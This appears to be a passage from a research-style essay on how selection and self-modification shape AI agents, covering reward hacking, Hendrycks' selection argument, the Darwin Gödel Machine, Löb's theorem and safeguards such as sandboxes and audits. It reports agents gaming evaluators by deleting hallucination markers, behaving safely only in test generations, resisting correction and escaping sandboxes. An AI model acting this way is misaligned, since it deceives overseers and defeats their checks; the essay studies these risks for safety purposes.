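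Repeated penalties can also make the surviving cheats harder to detect, as they did with Ofria's organisms. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in model training, where a monitor that works well at first may later fail to detect cheating. The paper's alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from a detected cheat to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the cheat. The developers delete these parameters after training. In the experiments, this deletion also prevented cheats that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments covered only small models and simple monitors, and the method needs access to the weights, so it does not directly apply to agents that rewrite code and instructions.

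#### How often to test safety

Safety tests cost money, so a developer might run them only in some generations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a way to think about this by treating successive versions of an agent as a lineage that has to divide its behaviour between two objectives without knowing which will be rewarded. It examines which division makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run.

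Take an extreme case in which the evaluator rewards only safety in a share q of generations and only ability in the rest, and copies of an agent that pursue the wrong objective leave no children. If a share f of the copies act safely, the lineage grows in proportion to f when safety counts and to 1 − f when it does not. Its long-run growth rate depends on

q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals q. Testing safety in 10% of generations would therefore favour lineages that act safely 10% of the time. Real evaluators are less severe, and an archive that keeps old versions protects a lineage from dying out after one bad generation. But the calculation assumes that agents cannot tell which generations test safety. If they can, selection favours acting safely in exactly those generations.

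#### Making up for the editor's losses

Scoring agents on safety does not change the transmission term, so selection has to offset whatever safety is lost in editing. In the earlier example, each child's rate of refusing harmful requests was 0.02 lower than its parent's. To keep the average refusal rate steady, the covariance between refusal rate and relative number of children has to be +0.02 in every generation.

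The less the versions differ in how often they refuse, the more strongly selection must favour refusals to offset the same loss. If their refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a version that refuses 5 points more than average needs about 40% more children than average, assuming that the advantage grows in proportion to the refusal rate. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, a version 2 points above average needs twice as many children as average. The evaluator must also measure differences of 2 points reliably, but a test of 200 harmful requests has a standard error of about 3 points when the true refusal rate is 80%. When versions have become nearly alike, a developer will usually gain more by making the editor preserve refusals than by selecting harder for them.

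## Whether selection favours agents that are hard to control

A developer can make an archive favour safe versions by scoring safety, but only while the developer decides what to score. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will gradually take this decision out of developers' hands, and that the AI agents that spread most widely will be hard to control. The argument has four premises:

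1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Companies and governments will compete, and the competition will determine which agents spread.
4. The agents that spread will tend to deceive people, preserve themselves, seek power and resist correction.

The first three apply Lewontin's conditions to AI. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Selection favours this because a lion that cared for all cubs would leave fewer of its own, although no lion plans how many descendants it will have. Unlike Omohundro's argument, this one does not need an agent that works out reasons to protect its goals. Hendrycks considers the outcome likely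 but accepts that global coordination could prevent it by limiting competition.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a related argument from evolutionary biology. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. They expect such systems to become risky long before they match human intelligence, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

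### Variation and inheritance among AI models

Hendrycks expects many kinds of agent because armies, companies and individuals want different things. They will also set different limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its own not to get caught. Current models already differ, for example in how readily they copied cheats in Vaid's experiments.

One objection is that a handful of companies make most foundation models, so a model may succeed because its developer has more money or better distribution, regardless of the model's traits. Hendrycks's example of web browsers suggests that this slows selection without stopping it. Microsoft kept Internet Explorer in use by preventing people from removing it and requiring it for some websites, but users still left for better browsers.

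Inheritance is also less exact than in an archive, because developers often train a new model from random weights. Hendrycks replies that the new model only has to resemble the old one for selection to work, and that it will, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. This is correct, but developers can also change what they reuse, which gives them a power that animal breeders lack. If a company's grader mistakenly rewards flattery, every model trained with it may learn to flatter, but replacing the grader could remove the habit in one generation.

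Agents might also acquire features from unrelated lineages, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Useful features could then spread without depending on chance mutations.

### Breeders, customers and escaped agents

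The main objection is that people control which AI systems reproduce. In a 2025 paper summarised in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection. They compare it to domestication, in which people breed the animals that suit them, including the tamest. Developers can likewise select models for docility, obedience and non-aggression. Boudry and Friederich see no clear reason why even a ruthless market would favour selfish traits when intelligent people with foresight do the choosing. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes that AI wants "nothing much".

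A related objection is that versions in a sandbox, a closed test environment, do not reproduce by themselves. Viruses also rely on cells to copy them, yet selection still favours viruses that get cells to do so. If an agent depends on people or an outer loop for copying, selection acts on the traits that affect whether they copy it. Aggression would probably make that less likely. Usefulness would help, and so would merely appearing useful, which Hendrycks lists as a separate trait that can spread.

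The breeding analogy is weakest on the question of control, because a dog that bites will probably do so in front of its breeder sooner or later, whereas an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do this without any intelligence. Breeders also get traits they never wanted, such as breathing problems in dogs bred for flat faces.

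Both sides accept that the danger depends partly on whether people control how AIs reproduce. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely, according to Open Forum, but warn that an agent could escape and go feral. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. These AIs would use the same energy, computing power and data as people. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports Müller and colleagues' view that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Attempts to remove it would also favour the copies best at avoiding removal.

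Researchers still disagree about how firmly people control AI's evolution now and how easily they could lose that control. HUN-REN reports that Müller expects evolving AI to be "particularly hard to control". Boudry thinks such a scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

#### What customers select for

Selection in a commercial market falls between selective breeding and natural selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, copy or ban. Each chooses deliberately, but they share no breeding plan. Customers want agents that obey them, which supports the domestication argument. But an agent that obeys its customer may still evade its developer's safeguards or harm other people, and customers may prefer an agent that does not keep stopping for approval.

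Consider a hypothetical market with two kinds of agent. Cautious agents ask for approval before risky steps and finish 10% less work. At the start, they make up 90% of all agents. Each month the number of agents of each kind changes in proportion to the work they finish, and customers also drop some of the hasty agents because of accidents. The share of cautious agents depends on how many hasty ones customers drop:

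| Months | No hasty agents dropped | 5% dropped each month | 15% dropped each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| 20 | 52% | 75% | 97% |
| 40 | 12% | 51% | 99% |

Cautious agents spread only if customers drop more than 10% of hasty agents a month. Customers might well do so if accidents destroyed their own files. They would have little reason to if the damage fell on strangers or nobody traced it to the agent. Markets therefore favour safe agents most reliably when whoever chooses an agent also bears the harm it does.

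The people who select agents may change too. Hendrycks expects companies to check an agent's work less carefully after months without finding a mistake. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages whose reproduction depends on how people respond to them, so selection can alter human behaviour as well as the AI. If users became less watchful, traits they once penalised could spread.

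### Which traits would spread

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to interpret. Either behaviour might spread even if every agent involved accepted every correction. The spread of "selfish" AI would therefore be poor evidence that agents were learning to deceive people or resist shutdown, and each of those traits needs a separate argument.

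On self-preservation, Hendrycks argues that a company is more likely to keep an AI so deeply involved in its operations that removing it would cause disruption than one that is easy to switch off. This is plausible, but companies keep old payroll software for the same reason, though it does nothing to prevent its removal. An agent could exploit this dependence by making itself harder to remove, but the dependence alone does not make it do so.

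The case that selection favours deception is stronger, because evaluators and customers can select only by what they observe, and agents already game evaluations. Open resistance to correction is less likely to spread, since it annoys the people who decide whether to copy the agent. Resistance is more likely to spread if the agent seems to accept corrections but ignores them when nobody checks.

Hendrycks also argues from history that competition has been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to neural networks, which perform better and play more kinds of games but are much harder to understand. This shift is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for results. It is weaker evidence that competition favours disobedience, because developers have also trained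 language models to follow instructions, as customers want.

### An archive run by researchers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear breeder scenario, because researchers wrote the rules for choosing parents and the outer loop does all the copying. Most of the traits in Hendrycks's fourth premise would bring its agents no advantage:

- **Self-preservation** gains nothing, because the archive keeps every working version.
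- **Resources outside the sandbox** do not increase the number of children unless they improve the agent's score.
- **Refusal to write changed versions** works against the agent, because one that never produces a modified child leaves no descendants.

Selection can favour deception if it raises the score. One version raised its score by removing the markers used to detect its hallucinations. In this archive, Hendrycks's argument is right about evaluation gaming but gives no reason to expect agents that fight to survive.

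If a different design let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, an agent could spread despite a low score by making the rule favour its own descendants. Agents would then control selection, even though people still owned the computers.

### Commercial models built with AI help

AI companies increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this has sped up progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

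METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

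METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and the contributions add up, progress without the extra AI help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports as one of METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

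Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

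By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

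Both accounts can be true. AI might write and debug code much faster while computing time or human decisions still delay the whole process, and the situation may have changed between October and late November. The October finding is better evidence about the size of the effect at that time because it came from a formal assessment of the whole process. METR and Google measured progress in different ways, so the contrast between the companies may be smaller than it looks.

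#### Who does the selecting

These figures don't directly measure who decides which models have successors. At both companies, people still appear to make the main decisions about which models to develop and release. Customers influence these decisions through what they buy, and rivals copy what succeeds. The AI mainly helps write code, run experiments and find faults, so it most directly affects the transmission term in the Price equation. A model that made its successors more like itself could pass on a harmful tendency even if it gave no competitive advantage.

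Models would gain influence over selection if they decided how to divide computing power among possible successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to make these decisions, at least at first, and so to determine which lineages grow. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. This control lets agents select their successors if it includes choosing which experimental models receive more training, but it gives them little influence if they only schedule experiments that people have already approved.

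Faster development also matters because, as Hendrycks points out, evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. With more generations a year, selection would act more often and people would have less time to examine each model. Speed does not determine the direction of selection, though. If developers reliably rejected deceptive models, faster turnover would remove deception sooner.

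### Evidence for and against the argument

The most direct evidence for Hendrycks's argument would be that, among equally capable and priced agents, those that are harder to correct gain more users or contribute more to later models. An experiment could test whether resistance to correction causes this advantage by offering customers two versions of an agent that differ only in how they respond to correction. If customers consistently chose the resistant version, perhaps because it interrupted them less, this would support the argument even if none of them wanted an uncontrollable agent.

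The argument would lose support if companies and customers regularly dropped agents after discovering deception, and if successive models deceived people less as competition grew. Researchers would have to measure deception with tests that the models could not recognise as tests.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends comparing versions against a fixed reference and measuring the rate of harm separately from the total. If harmful incidents rise from 100 to 200 while agents do four times as much work, the rate per unit of work has halved. It also recommends tracking changes along lineages and the spread of unsafe behaviour among systems.

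Even a rising rate of deception would not show that selection was the cause. Every developer might be using a training method that produces deception, in which case the deceptive models would have no more successors than the others. This would be just as dangerous, but the remedy would be to change the training method. Reducing competition would help only if it gave developers time to make that change.

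The decisive evidence for the ecosystem scenario would be a population of agents that kept copying itself onto computers without the computer owners' permission, with some variants spreading faster than others. A single escaped copy would reveal a security failure, but it would start an evolving population only if it left varied descendants that could also reproduce.

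## Limits placed on self-modification

Developers can limit self-modification by requiring each change to meet a standard, or by preventing the agent from changing parts of the system. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets a very strict standard, under which a Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite of its code will increase expected utility before making it.

### The proof condition

The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be any ordinary learning method, and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. For each replacement program it considers, the searcher tries to prove that

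u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

If it succeeds, the machine runs the replacement, which can overwrite everything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side accounts for any better replacement the searcher might find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that such a change is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. But it is optimal only by the standard of u, so a machine with a badly chosen u could prove that a harmful change was optimal. It would also tend to keep that u, because it evaluates changes with its present utility function, like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe.

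Finding the proofs could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If these programs are built from 10 possible instructions and the one that works is 20 instructions long, it gets 1 in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, a computer that runs a billion steps a second would take about three million years to find the proof. A better searcher could shorten this enormously, and Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any initial searcher.

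The axioms are a harder problem because, for a coding agent, a Gödel machine would need axioms describing how a model with billions of weights will respond to each change and what future users will ask for. Nobody knows how to write these. The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even one that looks obvious to an engineer, and Schmidhuber accepts this as a fundamental limitation.

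### The Löbian obstacle

Even with good axioms, a machine has trouble approving changes to its own reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Their work ran into the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

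Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a child that follows the same rule. The parent cannot foresee everything the child will do, so it needs to prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for a statement φ, then T also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer. If the parent could prove the general claim for every action, it could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

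The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting this together with L gives a proof of φ.
2. T can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Together with the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. So T proves L.
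4. By step 1, T therefore proves φ.

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for Gödel machines. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But a faster searcher would also cause later rewrites to happen sooner, so the machine has to show that those rewrites will do no harm. The natural argument is that the searcher will have proved them useful, but the theorem blocks this argument unless the machine can show that what the searcher proves is true.

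Theorists have suggested several ways around the obstacle:

- The parent can prove that a weaker formal system is reliable and build a child that uses it. But each generation can then prove less than the one before.
- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.
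- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.
- An agent could rely on estimates that it revises when it finds new arguments, instead of on proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers it plausible that such an agent could trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

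Trusting successors too readily causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent has to press a button eventually, but any day will do. Each day it decides that it can safely wait because tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. In their formal model, simple approaches either permit this mistake or prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

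These results assume that the parent and child are about equally good at reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also discusses the harder case where the successor is more intelligent than its maker, so the maker cannot check the successor's decisions by working them out itself.

The Löbian obstacle does not stop today's self-improving systems, because none of them requires a proof. But it means that a parent cannot guarantee that all its descendants are sound merely by giving them its own standard of proof. Tests avoid the obstacle, but they provide evidence only about the situations tested.

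### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem limits how well a separate program can check each child before it runs. If some programs have a certain property of what they do and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

If a checker could always determine whether a program would ever delete a file, it could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in a harmless simulation and then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file exactly when P finishes.

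Some self-modifying agents can be verified despite Rice's theorem, which is sometimes taken to mean that none can. A checker can approve the programs it is able to verify and reject all others. It will reject some safe agents, but this may be acceptable. Developers can also require agents to write code in a form that is easy to check. If a program must stop within a million steps, a checker can find out what it does with a given input by running it. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Rice's theorem is about infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

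Agents built on foundation models present more pressing difficulties. The agent's next action depends on the model's answer as well as the scaffold's code, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A checker also needs a precise property to look for, such as "deletes a file", and "harms the user" is not precise enough. Developers can often avoid having to predict behaviour by blocking an unwanted action when the agent attempts it.

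### What working systems keep fixed

No working system described here demands proof, but all of them keep some parts beyond the agent's control.

| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own Python code | Parent selection, archive rules, benchmark tasks, foundation model |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Task agent and meta agent, including prompts, tools, memory and logging | Parent selection, evaluator, task data, foundation model, number of iterations |
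| Coding agent with written values | The program it is improving, its tools and its notes | Values, safety rules, task description, scoring, foundation model |
| Organon | Candidate programs and its own search procedure | Official evaluator, budget of 100 candidates |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the boundary between what the agent can and cannot modify is somewhat unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that the archive rules and parent selection were fixed, but their ethics statement lists "evaluation harnesses", the code that runs the tests, alongside the agent's own code as open to self-improvement. An agent can also influence an evaluator it cannot edit if the evaluator relies on evidence the agent produces. For example, one version of the agent removed the markers used to detect hallucinations and did not need to change the detector.

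In the coding-agent study, Liang and colleagues enforced the limits by restoring the value statement and the safety rules before each session. The rules told the agent to verify its work, stay inside its workspace and leave the benchmark and scoring alone, and separate scripts checked the task files for leaked answers. Restoring the text prevents small rewordings from adding up over many sessions, but the agent's code and notes carry over, so a habit can persist in them. Restoration also preserves poorly chosen values, as it did with the conservation values on the fishing problem.

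#### Letting agents choose the parents

In a side experiment for *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agents edit the rule for selecting parents. The initial rule picked parents at random, and the newest version in the archive then controlled the rule and could rewrite it. Within a few iterations of every run, the agents had replaced random choice with a rule that added a bonus to the scores of versions with few children. Some later rules also gave bonuses for diversity or recency.

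| Parent selection | Average test score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Editable by the agents | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule written by the researchers | 0.532 |

The starting agent scored 0.030. The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant, so the experiment is not evidence that keeping parent selection fixed holds the agents back. Making it editable is also risky because an agent might add a bonus for recent versions. This would favour the version that wrote the rule and its close relatives, even if the agent added the bonus only to improve the search. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any agent deliberately favoured its own descendants.

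### Sandboxes, hidden tests, logs and rollback

Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagents in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox. The agents could change files only in a restricted workspace and had no general internet access, although they could install common software packages from a local copy. They also had limits on time, memory and computing power. A sandbox like this protects the host computer and stops runaway programs regardless of the agent's code, as long as the sandbox has no vulnerabilities. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI evaluation shows that developers cannot assume a sandbox is secure.

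A sandbox does not make the agent safer, and it can hide a problem. If an agent loses its rule against deleting files, the loss does no damage in a disposable container, so it may go unnoticed until the agent works on a real computer. The DGM's developers did not use their evolved agents in real projects.

Hidden test tasks prevent a different mistake, overrating a version that has adapted to the tasks used for selection. For paper review, the hyperagents could read their results on 100 training papers, the outer loop picked parents by their results on 100 others, and a final 100 stayed hidden until the end. Hidden tasks can reveal that a lineage has gamed its evaluator, but only after selection has favoured it. If the developers use the hidden results to choose between runs, they are selecting on those tasks too. They also have to keep the tasks hidden from every part of the system. In the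 DGM, the model that diagnoses failures sees the official tests, and the main protection against leaks is an instruction to propose only general improvements.

Logs help people find out where a change came from. Zhang and colleagues recorded every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and result for the hyperagents, and published the records. Such records have already helped outsiders. Rong He found from the DGM's public logs that its edits were not aimed at the chosen failures. But logging does not by itself prevent any change, and a log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. Hyperagents can edit their own logging code, so an auditor should rely on records made by the outer loop.

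When an audit finds a harmful change, the developer can roll the agent back to an earlier version. The DGM's archive makes this easy because it keeps every working version, but that includes the harmful one, which the outer loop can pick as a parent again unless someone removes it. Rollback also cannot unsend a message or undo damage outside the agent. If the agent's memory survives, some of the unwanted behaviour may survive too, as Tallam found after restoring an agent's self-description.

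Gradual losses make it hard to decide which earlier version to restore. If refusals of harmful requests fall by 2 percentage points in every generation, no single version marks the point where the lineage went wrong. Regression screening can catch some losses before they spread, but it misses those too small to fail a test. Developers therefore need to set a minimum acceptable refusal rate in advance and measure every version against it.

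### A goal stack with a fixed top layer

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a design that limits changes to goals in particular. The agent has five layers of goals:

1. A safety constitution, which nobody can change while the agent operates.
2. The agent's founding mission.
3. The goals of its owner.
4. Goals for improving itself, which the agent draws from experience.
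5. The current task.

A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent can adopt a new subgoal without asking if the subgoal stays within the higher layers, requires no new permissions, has a measurable result, is limited in time or cost, and is reversible. Changing the founding mission requires the owner's approval. An outside control system, run under a separate administrator account, holds the permissions, hidden tests, audit log and shutdown mechanism. The agent cannot write to any of these.

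The control system accepts a new version only if it beats the old one on hidden tasks by a set margin, reaches a minimum safety score and adds no more than a set amount of risk. The new version must also come with a full record of its origin and a way to restore the old version. The minimum safety score matters because added risk is measured only against the previous version. If each change is allowed to add 0.01 to a risk score, 20 changes could add 0.20.

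Yang reports no implementation, so the design is untested. It addresses a weakness of agents that judge each new goal only by the previous ones, because its top layer gives every version the same reference point. But a model's interpretation of a safety rule can change even when the wording is fixed. Suppose the constitution forbids destroying the owner's data, and the agent adopts the subgoal of keeping the disk less than 80% full. The subgoal does not contradict the constitution, but it gives the agent a reason to decide that old files are rubbish. A person or system still has to judge whether a new goal narrows a higher one or undermines it.

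The DGM's developers suggest a simpler version of the idea, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. They also see a problem with writing safety principles into the agent from the start, because the system would need a reason to keep them. The unmodifiable part would stay in place however the agent changed itself, but it could stop only the problems it could detect.

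### Control and creativity

Any limit on self-modification may also exclude useful changes. In *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe this as a tension between control and creativity. People value open-ended search because it produces results they did not anticipate, but they cannot easily write safety rules for such results. Ecoffet et al. ask whether anyone can steer an open-ended system productively and predictably without losing its creativity.

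In the DGM, a rule that rejected every child scoring below its parent would have ended the lineage of the version that scored best on SWE-bench at iteration 4, and requiring a proof for each edit would probably have ended it at the first edit.

Limits differ, however, in how much they reduce creativity. A sandbox restricts what an agent's actions can affect but leaves it free to try almost any design. In the side experiment with parent selection, a fixed rule did no measurable harm. The evaluator is the hardest case because keeping it out of the agent's reach protects against the most direct form of gaming, but, as Taylor's analysis implies, adaptation eventually stops if the evaluation never changes.

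In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that fixed selection and evaluation make their experiments more stable and safer, but prevent the system from being fully self-modifiable. As future work, they propose letting it modify its search procedure and evaluation, then its execution environment and eventually its hardware. Because the execution environment includes the sandbox, this plan would gradually let the system change the parts that now serve as safeguards.

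Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that the risks of open-ended AI have received too little attention. In their view, a system that keeps generating new behaviour is hard to predict, control and keep aligned with what people want, so developers and policymakers need to work on safety alongside capability. This puts the burden on developers who want to make another part editable to explain what will replace the protection they are giving up. For parent selection, the evidence so far gives them little reason to take the risk.

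### Changes that outpace review

Most of these safeguards depend on people having time to use them. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them, and that current safeguards may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They see the main challenge as balancing the systems' benefits against how much people are willing to trust them, since absolute guarantees may not be possible.

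The DGM's SWE-bench run produced 80 attempts in about two weeks, or about six a day, so one person could have read every edit. If a system made 1,000 edits a day and each took 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 42 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random 5% would take only two or three, but if a lineage contained ten harmful edits, there would be a 60% chance that the reviewers saw none of them. Automated reviewers could read every edit, but selection might then favor edits that they overlook.

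Developers can also slow the loop down. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait applies to the step from one model to the next, but not to an agent's edits to its scaffold, so it would not have slowed the DGM, which kept the same foundation model throughout.

The 14-day wait gives people time to test a model before it helps to build its successors. It would probably slow research only modestly. If a company produced a new frontier model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time before the next one, and older models could continue the research in the meantime. Testers could run a large set of automated tests in two weeks, but they might miss a fault that appears only after weeks of use. The wait will also do little good unless the company is prepared to extend it when the tests find a problem.
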